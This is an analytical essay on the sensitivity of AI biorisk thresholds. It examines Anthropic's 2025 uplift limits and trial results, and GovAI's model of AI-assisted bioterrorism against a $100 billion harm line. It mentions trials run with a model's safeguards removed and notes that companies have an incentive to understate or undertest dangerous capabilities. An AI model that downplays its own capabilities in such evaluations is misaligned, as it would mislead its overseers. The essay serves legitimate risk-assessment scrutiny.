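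The reply justifies asking the question, but it does not make 1.78 a measure of safety under severe uncertainty. Someone still has to decide whether errors of that size are plausible. In a 2013 review, quoted in Sniedovich's *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), Hayes, Barry, Hosack and Peters object that users of the method bring in plausibility "in an ad hoc manner", which contradicts the method's premise that they cannot say which values are more likely. Sniedovich (2022) was still accusing the method's proponents of misjudging its place in decision theory. The dispute makes little practical difference to a reviewer, because an info-gap result is a joint switching factor and, like the 29% margin for Option Willow, has to be compared with past errors or other evidence.

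### What a one-input table can show

A table of one-input switching values can show that no single error within a stated range would reverse the decision if all the other inputs were right. This is useful when one input is in dispute and the others are well known.

The chance of an attempt has no switching value in the developer's chain, but it can still matter. With the ranges from the first section, learning that this chance is exactly 0.2 would lower the chance of crossing the line from 8.9% to 7.0%. Learning instead that the chance of production is exactly 0.05 would lower it to 2.5%. The table doesn't give these results because they depend on how wide the ranges of all the inputs are.

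The length of the table can also mislead. Suppose the developer splits the production step into three, such as getting the ingredients, making the agent and building a device to spread it, and chooses probabilities whose product is still 0.05. The table now has six rows instead of four, each with a factor of 10, and looks more thorough. But the estimate reaches the line if each of the six inputs is too low by a factor of only 1.47. Splitting the step doesn't necessarily weaken the claim, since the smaller steps may be easier to estimate accurately, but it makes each row less informative about the claim as a whole.

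Sums have the same problem. Every margin in Option Willow's table was at least 16%, but if the benefits are 9% lower than forecast and every cost is 9% higher, Willow no longer pays for itself. The 9% comes from the table's present values, where the total margin of £582,000 is 9% of the benefits and costs added together. The table can't show whether the same optimistic planner produced all five forecasts and so might have got them all wrong in the same direction.

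## Anthropic's 2025 limits on bioweapons uplift

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published two limits in 2025 that work like switching values for a single input, uplift in planning a biological attack. According to its threat analysis, an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Anthropic then measured an uplift of 2.53 times for its newest model in a trial and had to decide whether that was far enough below 2.8.

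### The trial

Anthropic reported the trial in its *System Card* (2025), the safety document released with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude, with its safeguards removed so that it would not refuse to help. Anthropic recruited the participants through two outside firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps.

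Anthropic had run similar trials for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, once with outside participants and once with its own employees. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | Score without the model | Score with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside participants | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | about 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, employees | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | about 2.1 |
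| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

These uplifts are ratios of average grades, not of chances of success. Every participant in the 2025 trial of the Claude 4 models made at least one critical error, so no one wrote a workable plan. The uplift in workable plans is therefore undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Groups this small also can't show that workable plans are very rare. If one plan in four were workable, a group of ten would still contain none about 6% of the time.

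### Limits from a hidden risk model

Anthropic writes that it is unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates come from a "probabilistic model", which it has not published. Like any switching values for a single input, the limits of 2.8 and 5 hold only if the model's other inputs are right.

A very simple model shows how much depends on those other inputs. Let r be the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack when attackers have only the tools of 2023, which is the baseline that Anthropic uses. An AI model with uplift U raises the risk to r × U, so the added risk is r × (U − 1). If the largest acceptable added risk is A, the switching value of the uplift is

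U = 1 + A ÷ r.

With a switching value of 2.8, the acceptable added risk A is 1.8 times r. If r is really twice as large as the analysts thought, A stays the same and the switching value falls to 1.9, well below the measured uplift of 2.53. For 2.53 to reach the line, r would have to be only 18% larger, or 11% larger if the line applies to the total risk instead of the added risk.

Anthropic's real model is surely more complicated, but it must contain something like r, and r is hard to estimate. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, a report published with the two models, Anthropic (2025) lists some remaining uncertainties, including the number of potential attackers and how long they would need access to a model before it helped them. In the simple version, 18% more attackers makes r 18% larger. The record of attacks on American planes left the attack rate uncertain by far more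 than 18%, so an 18% error in the number of people attempting something much rarer would be unsurprising.

### How close 2.53 is to 2.8

The switching factor for the uplift is 2.8 ÷ 2.53, or 1.11. The uplift reaches 2.8 if the assisted group's average rises from 63% to 70%, or if the control group's average falls from 25% to 22.5%. It also reaches 2.8 if both averages are wrong by less, with the assisted group at 66.4% and the control group at 23.7%.

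One participant can change the control group's average by that much. In a group of ten, the average falls by 2.5 points if one person scores 25 points lower. In a group of eight, 20 points is enough. If one control participant who scored 25% had scored zero instead, the measured uplift would have been 2.8 in a group of ten and 2.9 in a group of eight. The assisted group's average is harder to move, because one member would have to score 56 to 70 points higher, and someone who scored the average 63% could gain at most 37.

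The measured uplift also depends on the grading scheme. When Deloitte updated its scheme, the uplift for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell 27%, from about 2.1 to 1.53. This doesn't show which scheme is better, but the change was much larger than the 11% gap between Opus 4's uplift and the limit. If the old scheme raised Opus 4's uplift in the same proportion, that uplift would be about 3.5, which is above the limit.

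### What "±" means

Anthropic does not define the "±" in the trial's scores. It could be the standard deviation of the individual scores, the standard error (the typical chance error in a group's average), or the margin of a 95% confidence interval around the average.

Suppose that it is the standard deviation and that each group had ten people. The standard error of each average is then 13 ÷ √10, or 4.1 points. This is 6.5% of the assisted score and 16.4% of the control score. Percentage errors in a ratio combine approximately as

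√(0.065² + 0.164²) = 0.177,

and the 95% range for the uplift runs from 2.53 ÷ e^(1.96 × 0.177) to 2.53 × e^(1.96 × 0.177), or from 1.8 to 3.6. The table gives the same calculation for each reading. The last column takes the trial as the only evidence about the uplift, and all the ranges are slightly too narrow for groups this small.

| Meaning of "± 13%" | 95% range for the uplift | Chance that the true uplift is above 2.8 |
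|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, ten people per group | 1.8 to 3.6 | 28% |
| Standard deviation, eight people per group | 1.7 to 3.7 | 30% |
| 95% margin around the average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 36% |
| Standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 | 43% |

Of the possible meanings of "±", the standard error is the least likely. In the earlier trial with Anthropic's employees, the assisted group averaged 57% ± 20% and the best participant scored 91%. If 20 were the standard error in a group of eight, the individual scores would need a standard deviation of 57 points, but scores between 0% and 91% that average 57% can't have a standard deviation above about 47.

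The other two readings fit the published scores. Elsewhere in the same system card, Anthropic calls a similar "±" on its refusal rates a "margin of error", which slightly favours the 95% margin. But those rates come from tens of thousands of automated tests, and the people who ran the trial may have used a different convention.

The meaning of "±" matters little for Opus 4, because the range includes the 2.8 limit under every reading, but it matters more for Sonnet 4. If "±" is the standard deviation, the trial gives 95% confidence that Sonnet 4's uplift is below about 2.4. If it is the 95% margin, the upper bound is 2.77, barely under the limit.

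A trial this small could not have shown that the uplift from a model like Opus 4 was below 2.8. Even under the most favourable reading, a measured uplift of 2.53 would need about 80 people in each group to give 95% confidence of that. With eight to ten people, the measured uplift would have to be around 2. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because an error of a few points changes the ratio more when the average is 25% than when it is 63%. If Anthropic could add only a few more participants, it should have put them in the control group.

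### The upper limit was out of reach

With a control score of 25%, uplift cannot exceed 4, because an assisted group with perfect plans would score 100%. The control groups in the earlier trials scored 24% and 27%, which cap uplift at 4.2 and 3.7. None of these trials could have shown the "significant additional risk" that Anthropic defined as an uplift of 5 times or more, however much the model helped.

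In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) noticed the same oddity. They pointed out that the limit would make sense if scores could go above 100%, but Anthropic had not given the range of possible scores.

Anthropic also stated the upper limit as a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, again without a definition. The term has at least three possible meanings, with different consequences.

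- The assisted group's average score is at least 80%. The trial could have found this, at an uplift of 3.2.
- The difference between the two scores is at least 80 points. With a control score of 25%, the assisted group would need 105%.
- The difference between the scores, divided by the assisted score, is at least 0.8. Ho and Berg suggested this formula, while finding it less natural than a simple difference. It equals 1 − 1 ÷ U, which is 0.8 exactly when the uplift is 5, so it is the same limit written another way and is equally out of reach.

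The evidence is mixed. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had said before the trial that an average score of 80% in the assisted group would indicate dangerous capabilities, and it listed this next to the same limits of 2.8 and 5, which supports the first meaning. But Anthropic also put the raw uplift in brackets after "5×", as if the two were equivalent, which is true only under the last formula. Under the first meaning, the upper limit for Opus 4 was a score of 80%, 17 points above the actual result. Under the others, no trial with this control group could have reached the upper limit.

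The problem also affects the lower limit, because even perfect plans can't produce an uplift of 2.8 if the control group scores above 35.7%. Control scores could rise because volunteers have more time or because better information is available online. The measured uplift would then fall, although the AI model had not become any less helpful. A ratio limit therefore also needs a maximum control score or a second limit on the assisted score.

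### The decision

Opus 4's measured uplift was below the limit for acceptable risk, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close" to the limit that it could not rule out the need for stronger protections. Comparing only the central estimate with the limit would have favoured releasing the model with the existing protections. The stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, include software that blocks dangerous biological information and better security against theft of the model. Anthropic released Sonnet 4, which had an uplift of 1.70, under the existing protections.

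The trial was only one part of the evidence. Biosecurity specialists who questioned Opus 4 noted substantially increased risk at some steps of acquiring a weapon, and the model did much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two automated tests of long biological tasks. But it was no better than its predecessor on a set of questions about bioweapons.

The decision followed from Anthropic's policy at the time, which required stronger protections if a model reached a danger threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, as does a reactor owner who asks the NRC for a change. The policy gives no figure for "sufficiently far", but Anthropic's decisions suggest a rough one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed with an uplift of about 2.1, which would have to be a third higher to reach 2.8. Opus 4 did not pass,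 and its uplift would have had to be 11% higher to reach 2.8. The company considered other evidence in both cases, so this is only a guess at how much room it wanted.

Anthropic described the protections as a precaution and said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. That makes the decision easier to defend on such weak evidence. Unnecessary protections cost money and block some legitimate biology questions until the company removes them, whereas leaving out necessary ones could help someone prepare an attack.

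### Limits that outsiders can't check

Ho and Berg's main complaint was that nobody outside Anthropic could tell where the limits came from. Anthropic had not published the grading scheme either, so readers largely had to take its results on trust. Ho and Berg also noted that AI companies have a reason to understate dangerous capabilities, or to test for them too little, because a bad result leads to extra safety work. They would place more trust in tests by outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

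They nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections, because the available tests could not rule out the danger. They also found that Anthropic had disclosed more than its competitors. None of the other companies they reviewed had set a clear risk limit for an individual test. In a 2025 comparison of seven AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, Anthropic was the only one with a human uplift trial. Critics could see that 5 times a score of 25% exceeds 100% only because Anthropic had published both the multiplier and the score.

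Anthropic says it withholds details of the attacks it is most worried about to avoid encouraging attempts. That is a good reason to keep the grading scheme private, since a list of the steps that matter would help an attacker. It doesn't explain why the company left out the range of possible scores or the meaning of "±", neither of which would help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic could also say whether its tolerance line applies to total or added risk, and how far the other inputs could move before 2.8 became the wrong limit.

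Anthropic shares its complete assessment with the partners who test its models before release, so they are better placed than other outsiders to ask about the hidden inputs. But a partner hired to question a model about biology may not be checking the risk model that produced the limits.

### What replaced the limits

By November 2025, Anthropic's list of biological tests no longer included the trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a different trial, designed for a higher danger threshold for help to state weapons programmes. In this trial, PhD biologists wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus, and Deloitte again designed the grading.

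Anthropic set two warning levels in advance: an uplift of more than 2, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of a possible 18. Participants using Opus 4.5 averaged a score of 66.8%, an uplift of 1.97, and 5.8 critical errors. This implies that the control group scored about 34%, so the uplift would have passed 2 if the assisted score had been about one point higher. The margin on critical errors was wider, because the average would have had to fall by 22% to reach the warning level.

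The control group's score had also changed. Participants in this trial had four days, compared with two in the equivalent trial for Opus 4, where the control group's score works out at about 27%. Measured against that earlier group, Opus 4.5's uplift would have been 2.4. Anthropic was right to compare people who had the same amount of time, but the choice of time limit can determine whether a model exceeds a ratio limit.

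Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 did not cross the higher threshold, but said the case was less clear than it would like. It considers the warning levels very cautious, because a single critical error would probably ruin a protocol, and said it might change them.

In 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy and began to explain its judgements in risk reports. Its danger thresholds have always been stated in words; 2.8 and 5 were limits for a test meant to show whether a model had crossed one. *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, gives the threshold for known weapons as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, which is nearly the same wording as in 2025. The notes report that Mythos Preview has probably crossed it. Once a company accepts that its strongest models need the protections, a limit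 of 2.8 no longer affects that decision.

The threshold for new kinds of weapon has changed more. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article on the technology news site The Next Web, reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to the article, Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. An uplift ratio can measure help, but it is unclear what ratio would count as substituting for an expert. The decision can also change if the company moves the threshold while every measurement stays the same, and a table of switching values for the inputs would not show that.

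Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller 2026 model, as giving "limited" uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but that word isn't precise enough to calculate how far the estimate is from a tolerance line.

Looking back at its 2025 models, Anthropic said in a report quoted by the American radio station WDBO that models such as Opus 4 were "well below" the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. This doesn't settle whether the May 2025 precaution was necessary, because the limits of 2.8 and 5 were about novices.

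### What happened in a laboratory

Anthropic originally said that the limits of 2.8 and 5 applied to a "real-world" trial. It used similar limits for written plans to be cautious, because a plan leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It reasoned that AI would help less with these than with writing, so uplift on paper should overstate uplift in practice.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives some evidence on the hands-on part. It describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The pilot found no uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. As with the written plans, a control group that scores highly leaves little room for uplift to appear.

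In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a much stronger test, a randomised trial of novices doing laboratory work with AI models from mid-2025. They estimated that the models raised success by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the models may not have helped, and its upper end is below 2.8. If it is a 95% interval, as is usual, the chance that the true factor is above 2.8 is about 2%.

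This result doesn't replace the 2.53, because that figure comes from a trial of planning on paper, while this trial tested work in a laboratory that somebody else had provided. Ho and Berg had warned that laboratory trials could overstate the danger by supplying equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, or understate it because participants have less time and motivation than a determined attacker.

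The total uplift could exceed 2.8 even though both results are below it. An attacker has to make a plan and carry it out. If these are separate steps, and each ratio applies to the chance of success at its own step, the total uplift is 2.53 × 1.4, or about 3.5. The plan scores are not chances of success, so 3.5 is not an estimate of the real uplift. But the same multiplication weakens the claim that a limit on written plans is cautious. If planning really became 2.53 times as likely to succeed, a laboratory uplift of 1.11 would bring the total to 2.8, and Hong and colleagues' interval extends well above and below 1.11.

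## GovAI's model of AI-assisted bioterrorism and a 100-billion-dollar line

Anthropic has not published the risk model behind its limits of 2.8 and 5, so most outsiders cannot test them. Luca Righetti, who works at the non-profit research organisation GovAI, has published a model with a figure and a range for every input. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how much the risk of one kind of attack would rise if AI achieved certain test results. The attacker is one person or a group of up to five, acting without orders from a state or a terrorist organisation, who deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

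He puts the present chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year. If AI systems reached two defined levels of capability and nobody added safeguards, the chance would rise to about 1%. Averaged over years with and without an epidemic, deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values each of the 12,000 extra deaths at $8.75 million, a figure from the US emergency agency FEMA:

12,000 × $8.75 million = $105 billion a year,

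which he rounds to $100 billion. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has a policy on dangerous capabilities called the Preparedness Framework. According to the summary of Righetti's report, the rise meets that policy's definition of "severe harm", which the summary gives as $100 billion. The estimate is therefore above the line by only 5%.

### The six inputs

The model multiplies six inputs for each of three groups of people, then adds the three products. The table shows the inputs from the main part of the report, with an arrow marking each one that AI changes.

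| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Chance of succeeding in the laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Chance of then overcoming practical obstacles, such as the police | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
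| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Each capability level is a hypothetical test result. At the laboratory level, a randomised trial shows that the share of science graduates who can complete a difficult laboratory task in three months is 10 percentage points higher with AI than without it. At the planning level, AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study.

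The planning level does not change any number in the table. Righetti expects AI to help people past the practical obstacles, but he also expects those who succeed in the laboratory with AI's help to be less capable on average than the few who succeed without it. He assumes these two effects roughly cancel.

### A margin of 5%

At $8.75 million a death, the $100 billion line corresponds to 11,429 extra deaths a year. The model estimates 12,000, so the switching factor is 11,429 ÷ 12,000, or 0.95. The factor is below 1 because the estimate is already over the line, and an input has to fall to bring it back. Three inputs scale the whole estimate, so they share this factor.

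| Input | Central estimate | Switching value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 19% | 10% to 40% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.38 million | 0.1 to 10 million |
| Value of a life | $8.75 million | $8.33 million | not given |

Righetti considers the evidence on epidemic severity among the strongest in his model, because there are historical records of natural epidemics. But the range for severity spans a factor of 100, and a 5% change in severity is enough to move the estimate across the 100-billion-dollar line.

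Rounding alone can determine whether the estimate crosses the $100 billion line. He derives the 20% chance of an epidemic from chances of 40%, 50% and 80%, whose product is 16%. With 16%, the extra deaths would fall to 9,600 and their value to $84 billion.

The value assigned to a life depends on whose lives the analyst is considering. TSA's figure for airline passengers, $9.1 million, would give a total of $109 billion. Most victims of a worldwide epidemic would live outside the United States, and the global value of $3 million that Righetti also mentions in the appendix would give $36 billion. The $105 billion leaves out economic losses, which Righetti estimates at about $0.57 million per death. Including them would raise the total to $112 billion and the margin to 11%.

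An input that affects only one group can change slightly more. Science graduates account for about two thirds of the extra deaths, so the number of graduates could fall by 7%, from 20 million to 18.6 million, before the total reached the line. The range for that input is 10 to 40 million.

### What OpenAI's framework says

The $100 billion figure is the summary's shorthand for the threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches "hundreds of billions of dollars". Righetti quotes this definition in full later in his report. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* also used "hundreds of billions" in its definition of catastrophic risk.

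OpenAI announced the current version of its Preparedness Framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Thirteen months later, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The same day, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to address new legal requirements, and that document also relies on the term "severe harm". In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still applies the framework to a new model and links to the 2025 update. Anyone using the definition of "severe harm" after that date should check whether a rewrite has changed it.

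The verdict depends on how one reads the definition.

- **Deaths per year.** An expected 12,000 extra deaths a year is "thousands of people". If that means at least 2,000, the estimate would have to fall by 83% to drop below the line.
- **Deaths converted into dollars.** "Hundreds of billions" suggests at least $200 billion. The $105 billion is then only about half of what the definition requires.
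- **Economic damage alone.** The definition counts deaths separately, so there is a case for leaving the value of lives out of the dollar figure. At $0.57 million per death, the economic loss is about $7 billion a year, far below the line.
- **A single event.** The definition describes an outcome, without any probability or period of time. Every epidemic in the model kills more than 10,000 people, so all of them qualify, and the definition does not settle how likely one may be.

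Righetti's conclusion that the scenario amounts to severe harm is therefore well supported by the deaths but poorly supported by the dollar losses. The 5% margin is measured against a $100 billion line that OpenAI did not write. It is still worth studying, because a developer or regulator could easily adopt a round figure like that, and the same calculations apply to a line of $200 billion.

### Rebuilding the estimate from the table

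The inputs in the table do not multiply out to 12,000 deaths. Among science graduates, 20 million × 1% × 26% gives 52,000 people who could carry out an attack today. At 0.03 attempts per million people a year, they would carry out 1.6 attacks in 1,000 years. The same calculation applies to the other groups, and each attack kills an average of 20% × 2.5 million, or 500,000, people.

| Group | Attacks per 1,000 years now | With AI | Extra deaths a year |
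|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 6.0 | 12.1 | 3,000 |
| Science graduates | 1.6 | 34.3 | 16,400 |
| Other people | 0.5 | 10.4 | 4,900 |
| Total | 8.1 | 56.8 | 24,300 |

The total is twice the published figure and is valued at $213 billion. The headline results show the same discrepancy. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises by 0.9 percentage points, and 0.9% of 2.5 million deaths is 22,500, not 12,000.

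The gap arises because the 2,000 and 14,000 are medians of 100,000 simulated results, a few of which are enormous. Righetti calls them expected deaths, which normally means an average.

The input table also mixes medians and means. The 90% range for deaths in an epidemic is 0.1 to 10 million. If the distribution is lognormal, as the report assumes, its median is 1 million and its mean 2.7 million, so the table's 2.5 million is close to the mean. The range for attempts by PhDs is 0.03 to 3 per million, with a median of 0.3 and a mean of 0.8, and the table uses the median. Multiplying medians and means together gives neither the median nor the mean of the result.

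One can approximate the mean from the published ranges. The simulated deaths with AI have a median of 14,000 and a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. The standard deviation of their logarithm is therefore about

ln(305,000 ÷ 1,200) ÷ 3.29 = 1.68,

and the mean of a lognormal distribution is its median times e^(1.68² ÷ 2), or about 58,000. The same calculation for the present risk gives 8,000, so the mean rise is about 50,000 deaths a year, worth $435 billion. About half of the 58,000 comes from the worst 5% of cases. That makes it sensitive to the shape of the tail, and a ceiling on the size of an epidemic would lower it.

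The chance of overcoming practical obstacles, for science graduates and other people, also has three published values. It is 33% in the summary's table and 26% in the main part's table, although both tables give the same results, and the text just before the main estimate mentions 50%. The results tables also label this row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed. Taking the label literally would give an estimate of 62,000 extra deaths.

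In the next table, multiplying the extra deaths by the switching factor gives the number of deaths needed to reach the line. A line of $200 billion corresponds to 22,857 deaths.

| Central estimate | Extra deaths a year | Value | Factor for $100 billion | Factor for $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated medians | 12,000 | $105 billion | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| Table values, 26% | 24,300 | $213 billion | 0.47 | 0.94 |
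| Table values, 33% | 30,100 | $263 billion | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Table values, 50% | 44,000 | $385 billion | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Approximate mean | 50,000 | $435 billion | 0.23 | 0.46 |

Using the mean instead of the median raises the estimate by a factor of four, even though the evidence is the same. To bring the risk back to $100 billion, safeguards would have to prevent 5% of the extra deaths according to the medians and 77% according to the mean.

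The mean is the right figure to compare with an expected cost because it gives catastrophic cases their full weight. GovAI's web page for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives different figures: a rise in risk from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion. At $8.75 million each, 10,000 deaths would be worth $87.5 billion, which is below the line. The $120 billion is close to the value of 14,000 deaths, which is the total with AI rather than the increase. If the line applied to that total, the medians would give a margin of 18% instead of 5%.

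### What the trial would leave to judgement

The laboratory trial would measure one change in the table, the rise in graduates' success rate from 1% to 11%. Righetti adds three others by judgement. He doubles the success rate of PhDs, because an AI that helps graduates should help PhDs too. He raises the success rate of other people tenfold. He doubles the rate at which graduates and other people try, because an attack that is more likely to work may tempt more of them.

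The next table removes these assumptions one at a time. The middle column scales the table's results down so that the full scenario matches the published 12,000 deaths. This scaling is only approximate because simulated medians do not move in exact proportion.

| Assumption removed | Value, scaled to 12,000 deaths | Value, from the table's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $105 billion | $213 billion |
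| PhDs succeed more often | $92 billion | $187 billion |
| Other people succeed more often | $85 billion | $172 billion |
| More people try | $57 billion | $115 billion |
| All three | $34 billion | $68 billion |

With the published medians, removing any one of the three assumptions brings the estimate below $100 billion. With the table's own inputs, the estimate stays above that line if only one assumption is removed, but falls below it if the assumption that more people try is removed along with either of the others. In both cases, the effect that the trial would measure accounts for only about a third of the total, so even a perfect trial would leave most of the estimate to judgement.

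The trial would not be precise enough for a 5% margin. If the other inputs are right, the verdict changes when the improvement among graduates is 9.3 percentage points instead of 10. Righetti's trial has 100 participants, and with 50 in each group, one person's success or failure moves a group's result by 2 points. A measured improvement of 10 points would have a 95% range of roughly 1 to 19.

The scaled estimate is just as sensitive to the assumption that better planning exactly offsets lower ability. It would fall below the line if graduates and other people overcame the practical obstacles 24.7% of the time with AI, instead of 26%.

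Such a trial result is also hypothetical. In the scenario, graduates become 11 times as likely to succeed, whereas Hong and colleagues' trial estimated a factor of 1.4 for a different set of tasks.

### One input at a time, and two together

Righetti also varies the inputs for science graduates from their present values, leaving everything else unchanged. If their laboratory success rate rises from 1% to 10%, the median stays below 10,000 deaths a year, because few graduates want to attempt an attack. If their rate of attempts rises from 0.03 to 1 per million instead, the median stays below 33,000, because few of those who try would succeed. If both rise, the median exceeds 100,000.

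Two separate tests would therefore understate the danger, because their increases add up to at most 39,000 deaths, less than half of what the combination produces. Righetti thinks the combination is plausible, since an easier attack may attract more people, and he warns that ignoring such interactions could lead to greatly underestimating the risk. These interactions are also hard to measure, because a laboratory trial cannot show how many people would be tempted to try an attack.

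Starting from today's values in the table, expected harm would rise by $100 billion if the graduates' success rate alone rose to 15.7%, or if their rate of attempts alone rose to 0.47 per million. Both values are outside Righetti's 90% ranges, which end at 4% and 0.3 per million. If both inputs rose together, each would need to grow by a factor of just under 4, to a success rate of 4% and 0.12 attempts per million. Those values are within the ranges, although the success rate is at the very top of its range.

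A reviewer who used a table that varies one input at a time would conclude that neither input puts present risk over the line, and would miss that the two together can. The table would mislead even before any AI trial had found a gain of 10 points, because an error in today's baseline has the same effect on the total as a change caused by AI.

### The eleven reviewers

In March and April 2025, Righetti asked six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, to make their own estimates. They read a draft of his reasoning and spent about five hours on the task. He paid the experts $1,000 and the forecasters $400. For each input, group and scenario, they gave a low and a high value. A web tool multiplied their answers, and they could then give a final estimate that differed from the result. Afterwards they saw a summary of each other's answers and could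 revise their own.

The reviewers' median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, and of deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The extra 6,000 deaths are valued at about $53 billion, which is below the $100 billion line and so reverses the verdict. The estimate would have to be 1.9 times as large to reach the line. The report describes the reviewers' results as mostly matching the author's, "if somewhat lower for some outputs". That is fair, since his own range runs from about 1,000 deaths to 305,000, but his median is so close to the line that a small disagreement changes the verdict.

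The experts' own estimates were further from the $100 billion line. Their median for deaths rises from 5,000 to 7,000, an increase worth $17.5 billion. Much of the difference is over how much AI would help. They thought the number of people able to make a known virus and get past the obstacles would grow from 75,000 to 350,000, while Righetti's estimate grows from 89,000 to 981,000. The experts' median chance of an epidemic triples, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for deaths rises by only 40%. These medians need not be consistent with each other, because the middle answers among the six experts can come from different people on each question.

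Some inputs went up and others went down. The superforecasters counted fewer "other people" than Righetti did, but thought all groups were more likely to try, about three times more likely in the case of graduates. The experts gave other people a lower chance of overcoming the practical obstacles. Both the superforecasters and the experts thought the chance of an epidemic depends on who carries out the attack, whereas Righetti used 20% for everyone.

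Whether the 11 reviewers' estimate crosses the $100 billion line also depends on the choice of average. Their typical 90% ranges are 100 to 68,000 deaths now and 550 to 250,000 with AI. Lognormal distributions fitted to these ranges, as before, give a mean increase of about 31,000 deaths, or $270 billion. The author's and reviewers' estimates are on opposite sides of $100 billion when based on medians, but both are well above $200 billion when based on approximate means.

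The two assessments fall on opposite sides of the line, but their chances of crossing it differ less sharply. If the extra deaths are spread in proportion to the total, the chance that they exceed the $100 billion line is about 51% on Righetti's figures and 36% on the reviewers'. For a $200 billion line, the chances are 35% and 24%. A reader who saw only "above" and "below" would think that the two assessments contradict each other.

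The 11 reviewers were asked for inputs, the likelihood of an attack and the number of deaths. The instructions did not mention OpenAI's definition or include a question about whether the risk exceeds any line, so the reviewers' answers are not evidence that they endorsed the comparison with $100 billion. The instructions included a warning that multiplying the probabilities of many steps as if they were independent tends to produce numbers that are too low.

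The disagreement also shrinks in a more dangerous scenario. Righetti adds a third capability, help with discovering more dangerous viruses, which raises the chance of an epidemic to 30% and its death toll to 10 million. His estimate becomes 50,000 extra deaths a year, worth about $440 billion, and the experts' estimate becomes 63,000, worth about $550 billion. Both are more than twice $200 billion, so here the medians are enough to reach a verdict.

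### A larger survey without the author's figures

The 11 reviewers saw Righetti's estimates before giving their own, which may have pulled their answers towards his. He acknowledges this and compares his results with a larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 46 experts and 22 superforecasters answered without seeing his numbers or reasoning.

Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic was about 0.3% a year, rising to about 2% in the scenario closest to his. That is an increase of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.9 in his model. If deaths rose in the same proportion, the extra harm would be worth about $198 billion. The survey question also covered laboratory accidents, which the model leaves out, so the true difference is probably smaller. This check raises the estimate by up to a factor of two, while the panel of 11 lowered it by the same factor.

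The survey is not fully independent of the model. Righetti used its answers as evidence for several inputs, including the 1% success rate for graduates, although he says he did not know the survey's median estimate of overall risk when he made his own. He gave other answers little weight. Estimates of how many graduates would attempt an attack ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million a year, and he suspected that some people had misread the question. Answers on whether an attacker could choose a virus capable of causing an epidemic formed two separate clusters, so a median would match almost no one's view.

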